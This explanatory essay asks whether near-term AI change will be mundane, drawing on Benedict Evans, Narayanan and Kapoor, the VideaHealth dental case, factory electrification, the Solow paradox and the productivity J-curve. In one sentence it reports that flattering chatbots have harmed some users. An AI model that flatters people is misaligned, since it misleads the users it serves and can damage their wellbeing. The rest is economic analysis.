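# Is near-term technological change more boring than expected? AI, slow adoption and the limits of forecasting

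## What does it mean to say that technological change is boring?

Some technology analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will change business and daily life slowly over the next few years, and mostly in ways that few people will find interesting. They say the same was true of earlier technologies, including some that changed a great deal in the end. This view is surprising in late 2026. In November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Yet in the third quarter American businesses outside farming produced only 2.4% more per hour of work than a year before, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. The 2.4% is the revised figure in the US Bureau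 of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026); the agency's earlier estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower.

This autumn has been startling for mathematics, but the year has been fairly ordinary for the economy. Whether that makes technological change boring depends on what "boring" means, and people who use the word seldom define it.

### Two claims in one phrase

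People who call technological change boring usually mean that the effects of a new technology will be mundane over the near term and that nobody can foresee them over the long term. Here, the near term is the next one to five years and the long term is fifteen years or more. Whether a hospital's billing office uses AI in 2029 is a near-term question, and what hospitals look like in 2045 is a long-term one.

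In *AI, tools and transformation* (2026), the independent technology analyst Benedict Evans describes companies full of repetitive work that nobody there has recognised as a problem, where hundreds of people may each be losing an hour a day. Someone has to spot the waste and work out a fix, and then the company has to buy it. Evans puts the sales process at 18 months. He also writes, at the end of the piece, that in every earlier shift of this kind the things that mattered had been impossible before, and no one had imagined them.

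The future can be both modest and beyond imagining because people use a new tool in two stages. They first use it for the work they already have, so an analyst can list that work, estimate its cost and make a fair guess at how much faster it will go. Later they use the tool for work that does not exist yet, and the analyst has no list to start from. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, make the same distinction about the Industrial Revolution. At its start, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

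The claims are still in some tension, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that the social impacts of AI in three to five years, well within the near term, are "anyone's guess", even if one considers only the spread of existing capabilities. They mention AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, both of which surprised most observers. If impacts even three years ahead are so uncertain, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that they will be boring.

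The claim that near-term technological change will be mundane is defensible if it is about totals. Budgets, training and regulation limit how fast total output, total employment and the way a bank or a ministry runs can change, so one can put a rough ceiling on the size of such changes without knowing what they will consist of. Strange things can still happen to individuals, such as a teenager falling in love with a chatbot.

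Either claim could also be wrong while the other is right. If American output per hour jumped by 10% in 2028 because of AI, that would refute the near-term claim but not the long-term one. The long-term claim is much harder to refute, since only a record of distant forecasts that came true would count against it, and collecting one takes at least fifteen years.

### Capability, adoption and effect

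Much of the argument about AI goes wrong because people confuse capability, adoption and effects. *Capability* is what a technology can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of capability. *Adoption* is the use of the technology by people and organisations, measured by how many use it and how intensively. If all 400 lawyers at a firm open a chatbot twice a week, adoption there is wide but shallow. An *effect* is a change in output, work or daily life that results from adoption, such as the firm's clients getting their contracts in two days instead of a week.

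The software industry shows that AI's capability and adoption can both run close to their limits while the effect lags far behind. It is the best place to check, because AI is good at programming and programmers took to it quickly. In a Substack note, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier many people hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and software engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code, more or less, at many companies. By his account, they still need the engineers, they release software moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether the people who use the software are any better off. Narayanan is not neutral, since he is a leading advocate of the slow view, and an unclear benefit is not necessarily zero.

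In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. So far they detect only small effects on jobs and productivity.

### The economists' vocabulary

Economists have long divided the path from laboratory to daily life into invention, innovation and diffusion. *Invention* is the creation of a new method or device, as when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. *Innovation* is turning an invention into something people can use, as OpenAI did when it put ChatGPT on the web in 2022. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through an economy over time. If 5% of clinics used an AI note-taker two years ago and 20% use one now, the level of adoption is 20%, and the increase is diffusion.

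Inventors can improve AI capabilities every month while most of the economy has barely begun to adopt the models of two years ago. That is roughly the situation in 2026, and it is why news about AI can seem at odds with economic data. Inventions make the news because they happen on a particular date, unlike their diffusion through the economy.

Economists use the term *general-purpose technology* for the most important inventions, which people use across most industries, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. It lit factories, then drove their machines, and then made the domestic refrigerator practical. A better tyre would not qualify. Carollo and colleagues think AI shows all the signs of being a general-purpose technology, and they expect its effects on productivity to be large and persistent. In their account, a general-purpose technology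 differs from other inventions because it adds to productivity growth for many years. That implies very little about any particular year, so someone can call AI a general-purpose technology and still expect 2028 to be boring.

Economists measure productivity in two ways. The first, *labour productivity*, is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 240 loaves in eight hours of work has a labour productivity of 30 loaves an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour productivity for the United States by dividing an index of real output by an index of the hours worked by everyone, including unpaid family members.

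*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If the bakery buys a second oven and gets to 36 loaves an hour purely because of the extra oven, its labour productivity has gone up and its TFP has not. If the bakers get to 36 with the old oven by reorganising their morning, TFP has gone up too. In the standard accounting:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

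The American figures show how much TFP growth can differ from growth in output per hour. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.6% and hours rose 0.2%, so output per hour rose about 2.4%. Labour's share was about 53%, which leaves about 47% for capital. If the stock of capital grew by 3%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, TFP growth would be 2.6 − 1.4 − 0.1, or about 1.1%, which is less than half the growth in output per hour. The rest would come from workers having more equipment.

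This matters for AI because companies are building data centres quickly, and more equipment can raise output per hour before anyone has learned to use it well. TFP comes closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a technology has made the economy more efficient. But statisticians calculate TFP by subtraction, so it includes any errors in measuring output, hours or capital.

### More boring than whose expectation?

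The claim that technological change is "more boring than expected" compares what happened with what someone expected. It is neither true nor false until the speaker says what is being measured and who expected what.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many heads of AI laboratories predict a century's worth of progress in the next few years. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" that includes a slightly milder prediction, a century of technological progress in a decade. If that is a forecast about output per hour, it means ten years' growth every year. Ten years of growth at the American average of 2.2% compounds to about 24%, so output per hour would grow by about 24% a year. Growth of 2.4% is very boring by comparison.

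But the forecast was about technological progress, which need not be measured by output per hour. A believer could point instead to mathematics, where the laboratory leaders' expectation does not look silly. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, as only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was solved within three months.

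For economists such as Carollo and colleagues, the same small effect of 2.4% makes the year about as boring as they had reason to expect. They note that ChatGPT was only three and a half years old when they did their analysis, and they think most of the transition still lies ahead.

Even a single forecaster can have a mixed record. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that the ones about social impact mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. "More boring than expected" doesn't describe those errors, because it applies only to predictions that get the direction of change right but overestimate its size.

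Public expectations are even harder to assess, because most people never had a number in mind. Instead, they heard stories, such as that AI would soon be manipulating elections. In Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, that has not come true, while AI companions arrived with little advance discussion. Anyone who feared election manipulation and had never thought about AI companions has found the period duller than expected in one respect and weirder in another.

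Williams points out that people who hold the superintelligence perspective are making two separate judgements, one about where AI is going and one about how fast and how far it will go. "More boring than expected" is an objection only to the judgement about how fast and how far. A person can make this objection and still think that the laboratory leaders are right about the direction, as Williams roughly concedes in the title of his essay.

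### Boring, unimportant and normal

To call a technological change boring is to say that it doesn't interest the people living through it. The change may still be important. Payroll software is boring, but a country whose payroll software stopped working would be in serious trouble by the end of the month.

Evans predicts that AI will bring very large changes but that people will stop finding it remarkable. *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, from Lenny's Newsletter, summarises his most controversial opinion as the view that AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones, but no bigger. That is still a large claim, given how much the internet changed newspapers, shops and courtship. In Farnam Street's interview transcript *Benedict Evans*, he expects people to build new things around AI for the next ten or fifteen years, and says that in ten years' time "it'll just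 be software".

"Normal" has caused more confusion than the other two words. It comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and it argues against a picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Many readers thought Narayanan and Kapoor were calling AI unremarkable. In their later guide, they reply that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

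Kapoor and colleagues make a claim about causes. An increase in capability leads to a change in society only through a long series of steps, and the benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, so institutions have many chances to intervene along the way. This doesn't limit how big the change will eventually be, and one could accept the whole account and still expect a turbulent 2030s. Kapoor and colleagues separate the size of the change from the obstacles to it in a chart. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks in the way. Kapoor and colleagues take both very seriously and call for dramatic institutional change.

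In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People who hold the superintelligence perspective expect this within a few years, which is within the near term.

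## Why would AI reach most organisations as ordinary software spending?

Evans bases his case for slow change on how companies find out that they need a tool and how they buy one, not on any weakness in the models. *AI, tools and transformation*, which he published in September 2026, begins by describing a typical big American company with hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces of software. Some are large systems that hold the accounts or the staff records, many are specialised applications, and one is an enormous spreadsheet that a whole department relies on. Often nobody knows how much of this software people use or what it all costs. In *AI eats the world*, a slide presentation that he updates from time to time, Evans (2025) gives 400 to 500 applications as typical for a large firm, up from dozens in the era of the personal computer. Despite all this software, the typical company is still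 full of dull, repetitive tasks.

Evans thinks that people who expect AI to eliminate both the tasks and the software misunderstand where software comes from. An employee who has never written code can now ask a model to build a small tool in five minutes, or to do the job directly. He thinks the idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley because they build tools for a living.

### Problems that nobody reports

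Most people do not think about how a machine could do their job. In Evans's example, a great divorce lawyer thinks about clients and cases all day, not about the ideal software for searching legal documents. A model that can write any program is of little use to someone who has no program in mind. In an earlier piece, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Evans argues that ChatGPT has not transformed the life of someone who opens it twice a week and on most days has no idea what to use it for. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects that this is a way to avoid admitting that demand for the product is unclear.

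Some people see the use of a new tool immediately. In *Looking for AI use-cases*, Evans describes how Dan Bricklin watched a professor work through a spreadsheet in chalk on a blackboard, and then wrote VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program. A computer to run it cost at least $12,000 in today's money, but it astonished accountants, who could do a week's work in an afternoon. A lawyer would have thought it very clever but seen no use for it in their own work. Evans told Lenny's Newsletter that programmers are now in the accountants' position with AI, while many other people are still slightly puzzled by it.

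An outsider can at least see the lawyer's missed opportunity, but Evans thinks that most of what companies have automated in recent decades was not obvious to anyone, including people who build tools. The waste was hidden inside some larger job, and the remedy was often to redefine the task. *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”* (von Hippel and von Krogh, 2016) gives an example. A manufacturer that asked for a cheaper way to make an expensive chemical it uses would get proposals for making the chemical. If it asked instead what the chemical was doing in its production process, someone might propose a process that doesn't need it.

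Cheap code does not help much with this, because someone still has to know what to ask for. Von Hippel and a colleague had earlier studied two new factory machines that engineers had built to fixed specifications. Both broke down repeatedly in use, most often because the specification had left out something about the factory. An AI model that builds exactly what a manager requests can fail in the same way, though sooner and at lower cost. The lower cost is a real gain because the manager can try again the same afternoon, but only if they have noticed the problem.

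### Needs that turn up with their solutions

Von Hippel and von Krogh propose that people often discover a problem and its solution together, as a "need–solution pair", rather than identifying the problem first and then searching for a solution, as textbooks on problem-solving assume. They imagine an employee who comes across new payroll software while wandering through a trade show. The employee had not thought that anything was wrong with the firm's payroll, but now sees a problem that the software might fix.

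In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker rolling a heavy machine on a wheeled skid. Wheels were already an old technology when Sadow, back at work, took the casters off a wardrobe trunk, put them on a suitcase and added a strap to pull it by.

In this scheme, a need and a solution form a viable pair if the benefit of meeting the need is at least as large as the cost of the solution. Suppose a clumsy monthly report wastes $30,000 of staff time a year. If software to replace it costs $100,000 a year, the company is right to put up with the report. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000 a year, the pair becomes viable, but nothing changes until someone realises that software could replace the report. AI can therefore make many solutions worth buying that no one buys.

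There is little evidence for this. Von Hippel and von Krogh say they can offer only illustrative examples. Stock-Homburg, Heald, Holthaus and colleagues (2020), in *Need-solution pair recognition by household sector individuals*, later looked for the process among people solving their own problems, not in companies. *Strategy, Problems, and a Theory for the Firm* (2016), a reply to von Hippel and von Krogh in the same journal issue, defended the view that value comes from solving problems and outlined a theory of how firms can do so. If firms can search methodically for problems worth solving, Evans's first obstacle is smaller than he thinks.

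Von Hippel and von Krogh suggest taking a list of changes that a department made and tracing each one back to see whether anybody had stated the problem before the solution appeared. A similar study of companies' AI purchases would show how many began with a need that nobody had noticed. Without such a study, Evans's claim rests mainly on his experience of the industry.

### What dentists wanted from an X-ray reader

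VideaHealth, a Boston start-up whose software reads dental X-rays, had a solution for several years before it knew which need would sell it. *VideaHealth*, a Harvard Business School teaching case (Lakhani and Klopfenstein, 2021), describes how the founder, Florian Hillen, started from the mistakes that dentists make. The average clinician missed almost half of one class of dark patches on X-rays, which can come from cysts, infections or tumours. By early 2021 the company's software was detecting 25% more disease than dentists did on average, so the technical problem was largely solved.

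Hillen still did not know who would buy the software. Insurers could use it to check claims, but in some American states only a licensed dental consultant may reject a claim. Independent dentists might want it, but many did not know such software existed. Chains of practices were easier to sell to but made up a smaller market. Among several possible benefits, the case mentions that patients might accept more treatment if software confirmed the diagnosis.

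Dentists liked VideaHealth's product mainly because they could show patients its coloured overlays on the X-rays, according to Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column on the economics of new technology. They didn't mind help with finding cavities, but that was not why they wanted the product. Many patients leave the surgery with a diagnosis and never come back for the filling. VideaHealth changed its design to suit the dentists' preference.

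Dentists already knew that patients were walking away, so the problem was not unnoticed in Evans's strict sense. It took time to discover that software for reading X-rays could help solve it. The company had built the software for diagnosis but ended up selling it as something closer to a visual aid.

The evidence that the overlays persuade patients is weaker than the evidence that they sell. In a controlled study, *Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, patients recognised decay significantly more often when a coloured overlay marked it than when an arrow pointed to it, but the AI-based explanation had no significant effect on their trust in the dentist's diagnosis. On its *ClinicalAI* page, VideaHealth tells dentists that trust follows when patients can see the problem. It advertises a 22% increase in the share who accept treatment and promises a practice about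 $80,000 of additional work a year. Both figures are the company's own, and Lakhani, who co-wrote the Harvard case, is an investor in the company and sits on its board. A rise in acceptance also doesn't show whether additional fillings make teeth healthier or are unnecessary.

If the sales figures are roughly right, dentists are subscribing to an AI system that outperforms them at a medical task, and it helps them complete more of the work they had already recommended, a change few people outside dentistry would notice.

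### From the spreadsheet to the system

Companies do a lot of work without dedicated software, and Evans describes their tools as ranging from improvised to institutionalised. Spreadsheets, email, shared folders and now chatbots are at the improvised end, and an employee can put them to a new use without asking anyone. At the institutionalised end, the company has settled on one correct way to do a task and pays for software that makes everyone follow it. Someone audits, secures and maintains that software, and takes responsibility when it fails.

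Evans gives the example of graduate hiring. A small firm that takes on five or ten graduates a year can manage with email, a shared folder and an online spreadsheet. The accounting firm PwC hires three or four thousand and uses dedicated software. Suppose both get 20 applications for each place. The small firm then has at most 200 applications, which one person can probably keep track of. At 3,500 hires, PwC has 70,000, spread over many recruiters. If one of them sorted a single spreadsheet column without the others, thousands of people could get the wrong letter. PwC would also need a record of who decided what if a rejected candidate alleged discrimination.

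A task moves towards the institutionalised end when many people do it often and in the same way, and when enough money or risk depends on it. Carta, a company worth $4 billion, sells a product that Evans says manages one spreadsheet for the finance director. Tasks also move back. A small team inside PwC filling a single vacancy may keep its candidates in a spreadsheet because the official system is too rigid. A consultant once told Evans that half the job was telling clients who used Excel to switch to a database, and the other half was telling those who used a database to switch to Excel.

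AI changes when organisations move a task from one kind of software to another. The firm with ten graduates can keep its spreadsheet for longer, because a chatbot will sort the applications and draft the replies. It might then consider having a model build something better, but in the meantime a salesperson may offer it a new application designed for firms of its size, which also solves a problem it hadn't thought about. Meanwhile, the supplier of PwC's big system adds AI features to it.

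This is why Evans expects AI to produce more software rather than replace it. Much of the AI a company buys will come as a chatbot subscription, a new specialised application or a more expensive version of software it already rents, and the finance department will record all of these as software spending.

### Giving out chatbots and changing the invoices

Over the past three years, big companies have given their staff Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. Evans says a small number of employees use it a lot, more use it a couple of times a week, and many hardly use it. He thinks a company that gave everyone a PC and the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983 would have seen much the same result. Giving everyone those tools was sensible, but it was not how companies made invoice processing efficient.

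When a company receives an invoice, a clerk checks it against an order, a manager in another department approves it, the finance team pays it, and an auditor may want to see the whole trail a year later. A chatbot can help the clerk read the invoice and draft a query to the supplier, but it cannot give the clerk authority to drop the manager's approval or to change the system that records the payment. Evans writes that a process like this may involve 50 or 500 people in five departments, three systems of record and four sets of regulations. To change it, the company has to make a decision and a purchase, which means going through the 18-month sales process.

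Evans gives no source for the 18-month figure, which he also described to Lenny's Newsletter as typical for large companies' software. Even at that pace, a sale that begins this month would close in the middle of 2028, well within the near term. One such delay cannot make the next five years boring, so his argument holds only if companies have many processes to change and limited capacity to change them. In the same interview, he suggested that a company's whole collection of software might look radically different in three to ten years. The lower end of that range is also in the near term, which makes an eventful 2029 more plausible than the tone of his essay suggests.

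Companies usually begin with pilots, in which a few people try a product on one process. Evans says that roughly half of these pilots work, which he considers normal. The causes of failure he lists in his 2025 slides are mostly common to any IT project, such as security, legal worries, old systems that hold data in awkward forms, and giving the product to the wrong people. He also lists error rates, which do reflect on the model. But because most of the causes are not specific to AI, the failure rate is very weak evidence about what AI can do.

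A successful pilot also shows only that the product works for one process, often with staff who were keen to try it. The company still has to work out which process to change next. In Evans's account, this is what puzzles boards, which have hundreds of workflows and five or ten pilots. If a company with 300 workflows runs ten pilots and half succeed, it has improved fewer than 2% of its workflows.

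The surveys in Evans's 2025 slides are consistent with this, although they are now more than a year old. In Morgan Stanley's September 2025 survey, about a quarter of chief information officers had at least one language-model project in everyday use, and about 40% planned none before 2026. Evans compares this with cloud computing, which he describes as "old and boring". In a Goldman Sachs survey, companies had moved only about 30% of their computing work to the cloud.

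Once a large buyer has decided, though, installation can go quickly. VideaHealth, now called Videa, says that the dental chain Heartland put its software into more than 1,500 practices in under ten weeks. Heartland was already running pilots by March 2021, when the Harvard case appeared, so the whole process took much longer, but the ten-week rollout suggests that installation was not the slow part.

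### Agents and visiting engineers

Evans's argument depends on problems staying hidden until a person happens to notice them. AI agents, which can use a company's files and programs to carry out long tasks, might find such problems themselves. An agent with access to the email, calendars and accounting system could detect that 300 people copy the same figures from one program to another every Friday, even if no employee sees all 300 do it. In a discussion of the essay on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader suggested that an AI tool that learned a company's workflows might find improvements by itself. Another thought that everyone would build their own tools.

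AI companies have also begun sending "forward-deployed engineers" to work in clients' offices, where they look for things to automate and build the software. Within Context's *Agents are making AI easier to use and harder to deploy* traces the practice to the software company Palantir, which uses what its engineers learn at clients to develop its products. If that works, building software for the tenth law firm should take much less effort than for the first, and engineers would find hidden problems faster over time.

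Evans accepts that a visiting engineer will spot opportunities that the lawyers have missed, but says these are tasks in plain sight, and that the more important problems are obscure even to an engineer. He told Lenny's Newsletter that it might take five or ten people a month or two just to work out which workflows to automate, and that companies don't have such people sitting idle. He thinks clients also pay a consultancy such as Bain to find out why they haven't already made the change and how their internal politics work. A slide in Evans (2026), *AI eats the world*, on the AI industry's new partnerships with consultants is titled "Automation takes a lot of manual labour".

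This reply is good about engineers but weaker about agents, because the essay does not discuss a machine that studies a company's routines. The 2026 slides give some support to that idea. Evans lists listening to a million customer calls a day and asking what stands out among the things AI might make cheap. A system that can do that could presumably do something similar for the accounts department.

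Even if an agent gave the finance director a list of 400 wasteful routines, the director would still have to choose among them, win over the other departments and take the blame if suppliers went unpaid. Within Context expects agents to make this harder, because a company that lets software act on its own has to settle new questions about who controls it. One Hacker News reader disagreed about most of the obstacles, arguing that other agents could test a new tool's security and check its maintenance and audit records, which would leave accountability as the only thing AI cannot supply.

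If that is right, the 18 months could shrink a great deal, since a director can accept responsibility in an afternoon. Who is right depends on how companies spend those months. AI could shorten the time spent comparing and testing products, but it would do less to shorten arguments between departments about whose budget will pay and whose staff will lose work. Evans offers no breakdown, and companies probably differ widely. The objection therefore weakens his claim that hidden problems will stay hidden more than his claim that large organisations are slow to act on them.

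### The work that does not exist yet

All of this concerns work that companies already do, but Evans thinks a new technology matters most beyond that work. His presentations divide the use of a technology into absorbing it, innovating with it and disrupting an industry. A company absorbs AI when it uses it to do existing tasks better, and in his 2025 slides Evans allows another 20 years for that alone. Innovation means creating products that were impossible before, and disruption means redefining the problem an industry tries to solve.

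Technology that organisations absorb as ordinary software spending can still have unexpected effects. American grocers introduced barcodes in 1974, and automated stock-keeping eventually let a supermarket carry about five times as many products. A manager who valued the system only by the clerical hours it saved would have missed most of its effect on the shop.

Evans's forecast of pilots and slow purchases covers only uses that someone can already budget for. His essay closes with the point that nobody had imagined what mattered in earlier shifts, and he advises companies to "presume radical uncertainty". He told Lenny's Newsletter that in 1997 anyone would have said the internet had nothing to do with taxi drivers.

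## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Evans's comparison of today's office chatbots with Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983 relies on a pattern that economic historians noticed in an older technology. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but growth in manufacturing output per hour did not speed up until after the First World War. Computers followed a similar course, with a shorter wait before productivity rose in the late 1990s. AI may well face the same delay if factories needed those decades to reorganise their work, but the precedent is much weaker if most of them were simply waiting for cheap electricity.

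### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. All the shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even if only one machine was in use. If the engine broke down, everything could stop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work.

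Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first they replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts as before. The mill now had cheap power from a dam upriver, but its workers would have noticed little difference.

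During the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could now shut down one department while the others kept working, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so these savings cut the total cost by less than 1%.

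The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space the belts had occupied. The US Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told fellow engineers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker was summarising what manufacturers had chosen to report, so his figures probably reflect the better cases. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

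Engineers understood the main benefit of factory electrification by 1901, but unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. One reason was cost. Unit drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest work. A motor shared by a group could be smaller, since the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which had always been built for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

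Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that worked, so unit drive spread most easily in new factories. Its spread also depended on the electric utilities. In 1909 manufacturers generated 64% of the power for their own motors, but by 1919 they bought 57% of it. To sell its power, the Detroit Edison Company offered in 1905 to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering work for free, much as AI companies now send engineers to their clients.

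The table shows the spread of electric motors alongside the growth of output per hour in manufacturing. The shares come from Devine, except the 1889 figure, which comes from the economic historian Paul David. The growth figures are calculated from an index that Devine reprints.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
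| 1889 | under 0.5% | 27% |
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | just over 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | about 78% | 72% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a minor source of factory power to the main one, while productivity growth slowed slightly. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%.

David's short 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made this delay famous. David argues that a new general-purpose technology needs new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and habits of mind, which typically take decades to put in place. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, adds that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. If adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and levelling off, the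 most factories convert around the halfway mark. Earlier conversions have by then lowered the industry's average cost, so each new saving is larger in proportion to it, and productivity growth peaks slightly after the halfway mark. American factories passed 50% electrification just before the 1920s.

That arithmetic assumes that a factory gets the whole benefit on the day it converts. A factory that installed group drive in 1905 and unit drive in 1922 would have counted as electric from the start but got most of its gain 17 years later. The electric share of power therefore overstates how far factories had changed by 1919.

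### Solow's remark about computers

In July 1987 Robert Solow, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon called this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. Productivity growth slowed further before it recovered. In the figures David cites, American output per hour rose by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, and total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.11%. Output per hour had risen by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972.

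Some economists argued that the statistics missed some of the gains. When an airline began answering its phones 24 hours a day, for example, the better service did not show up in measured output. Such omissions must have been common, but they explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if they became more serious at about the time growth fell.

Others thought people had oversold the computer. The economist Daniel Sichel pointed out that computers were still a small part of the economy. From 1987 to 1993, companies' stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year, but the income from it was only about 0.9% of output. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about 0.15 percentage points a year, and software added about 0.1 more. The small effect of computers is therefore unsurprising, but, as David objects, this does not explain why TFP growth collapsed.

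David preferred to see the slowdown as a transition like the one in the factories. During the 1980s, companies replaced many computer systems designed for particular jobs with personal computers running general-purpose software. Employees could produce handsome documents and slides, but the new machines did little to change how people worked together. Employees used many of these machines part of the time as simple terminals for the mainframe, the large central computer that the company had kept running. David likens this to group drive, in which factories bought electric motors but kept the shafts.

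*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates that US output per hour grew about 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995 and about 3.1% from 1995 to 2004. It attributes roughly half of the increase to information technology, and some of that came from the computer industry getting better at making computers. The faster growth began about 25 years after the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971 and lasted less than ten years. From 2004 to 2012, growth was back at about 1.6% a year.

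New firms may have done much of the reorganising, since they, like new factories in the 1920s, had no old system to protect. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find that firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. But young firms accumulate jobs in any period, so the 42% doesn't measure the effect of computers. When Esposito and Zhang compare industries, they find a clear early shortfall of jobs at older firms in those most exposed to automation. Their estimates of the later growth of newer firms in those industries are too imprecise to be conclusive.

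The comparison between the computer and the dynamo, or electric generator, has critics. The economist Jack Triplett argued that computing power had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that little could be inferred about one from the timing of the other. David replied with Sichel's estimates of the price of computer *services*, meaning what users get from hardware and software together. That price fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, against 7.0% a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. David added that, because software had become so bloated, a faster processor did not make the user proportionately faster.

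The reply is a good answer to Triplett, but the same price figures are a problem for David. The price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The steepest fall came just before the productivity surge, as one would expect if factories had mainly been waiting for cheaper power.

David thought the analogy with electricity was a reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but he did not think it guaranteed a surge in productivity or showed when one might come. The similar numbers in the two cases were probably coincidences.

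### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation could also make productivity look worse than it is, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a general-purpose technology, firms must make complementary investments, such as retraining staff and redesigning processes. Statisticians record the cost of this work but mostly not what it creates, because firms do not buy or sell better processes. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms are investing and rises steeply when the investment pays off, forming a J on a graph.

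Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. In the first year it moves ten of them to redesigning the work around a new technology, and the other 90 make 90 units. Statisticians count 100 paid workers and 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten workers have also produced a new process that the firm will use for years. If that process is worth as much as the ten units they would otherwise have made, the firm's total output hasn't fallen, and statisticians are missing part of it during this phase.

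In the second year all 100 workers return to production and the redesign lifts output to 115 units, so measured productivity rises by 28% in a year. Now statisticians miss an input, because the new process is unrecorded capital. If we assume this capital must earn 30% of its cost each year to cover wear and a normal profit, then three of the 15 extra units are its ordinary return, since the process cost ten units. The other 12 are a true gain in efficiency, but the official TFP figure would include all 15.

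The firm really does make 115 units, and its workers produce 15% more per hour than before the redesign. But it is a mistake to treat the whole increase as a gain that required no investment. If the redesign had taken ten people five years, the firm would have given up 50 units of output, and an ordinary return on that investment would have accounted for all 15 extra units. The statistics would then have shown a long slump followed by a strong recovery, even though the firm had only made an average investment.

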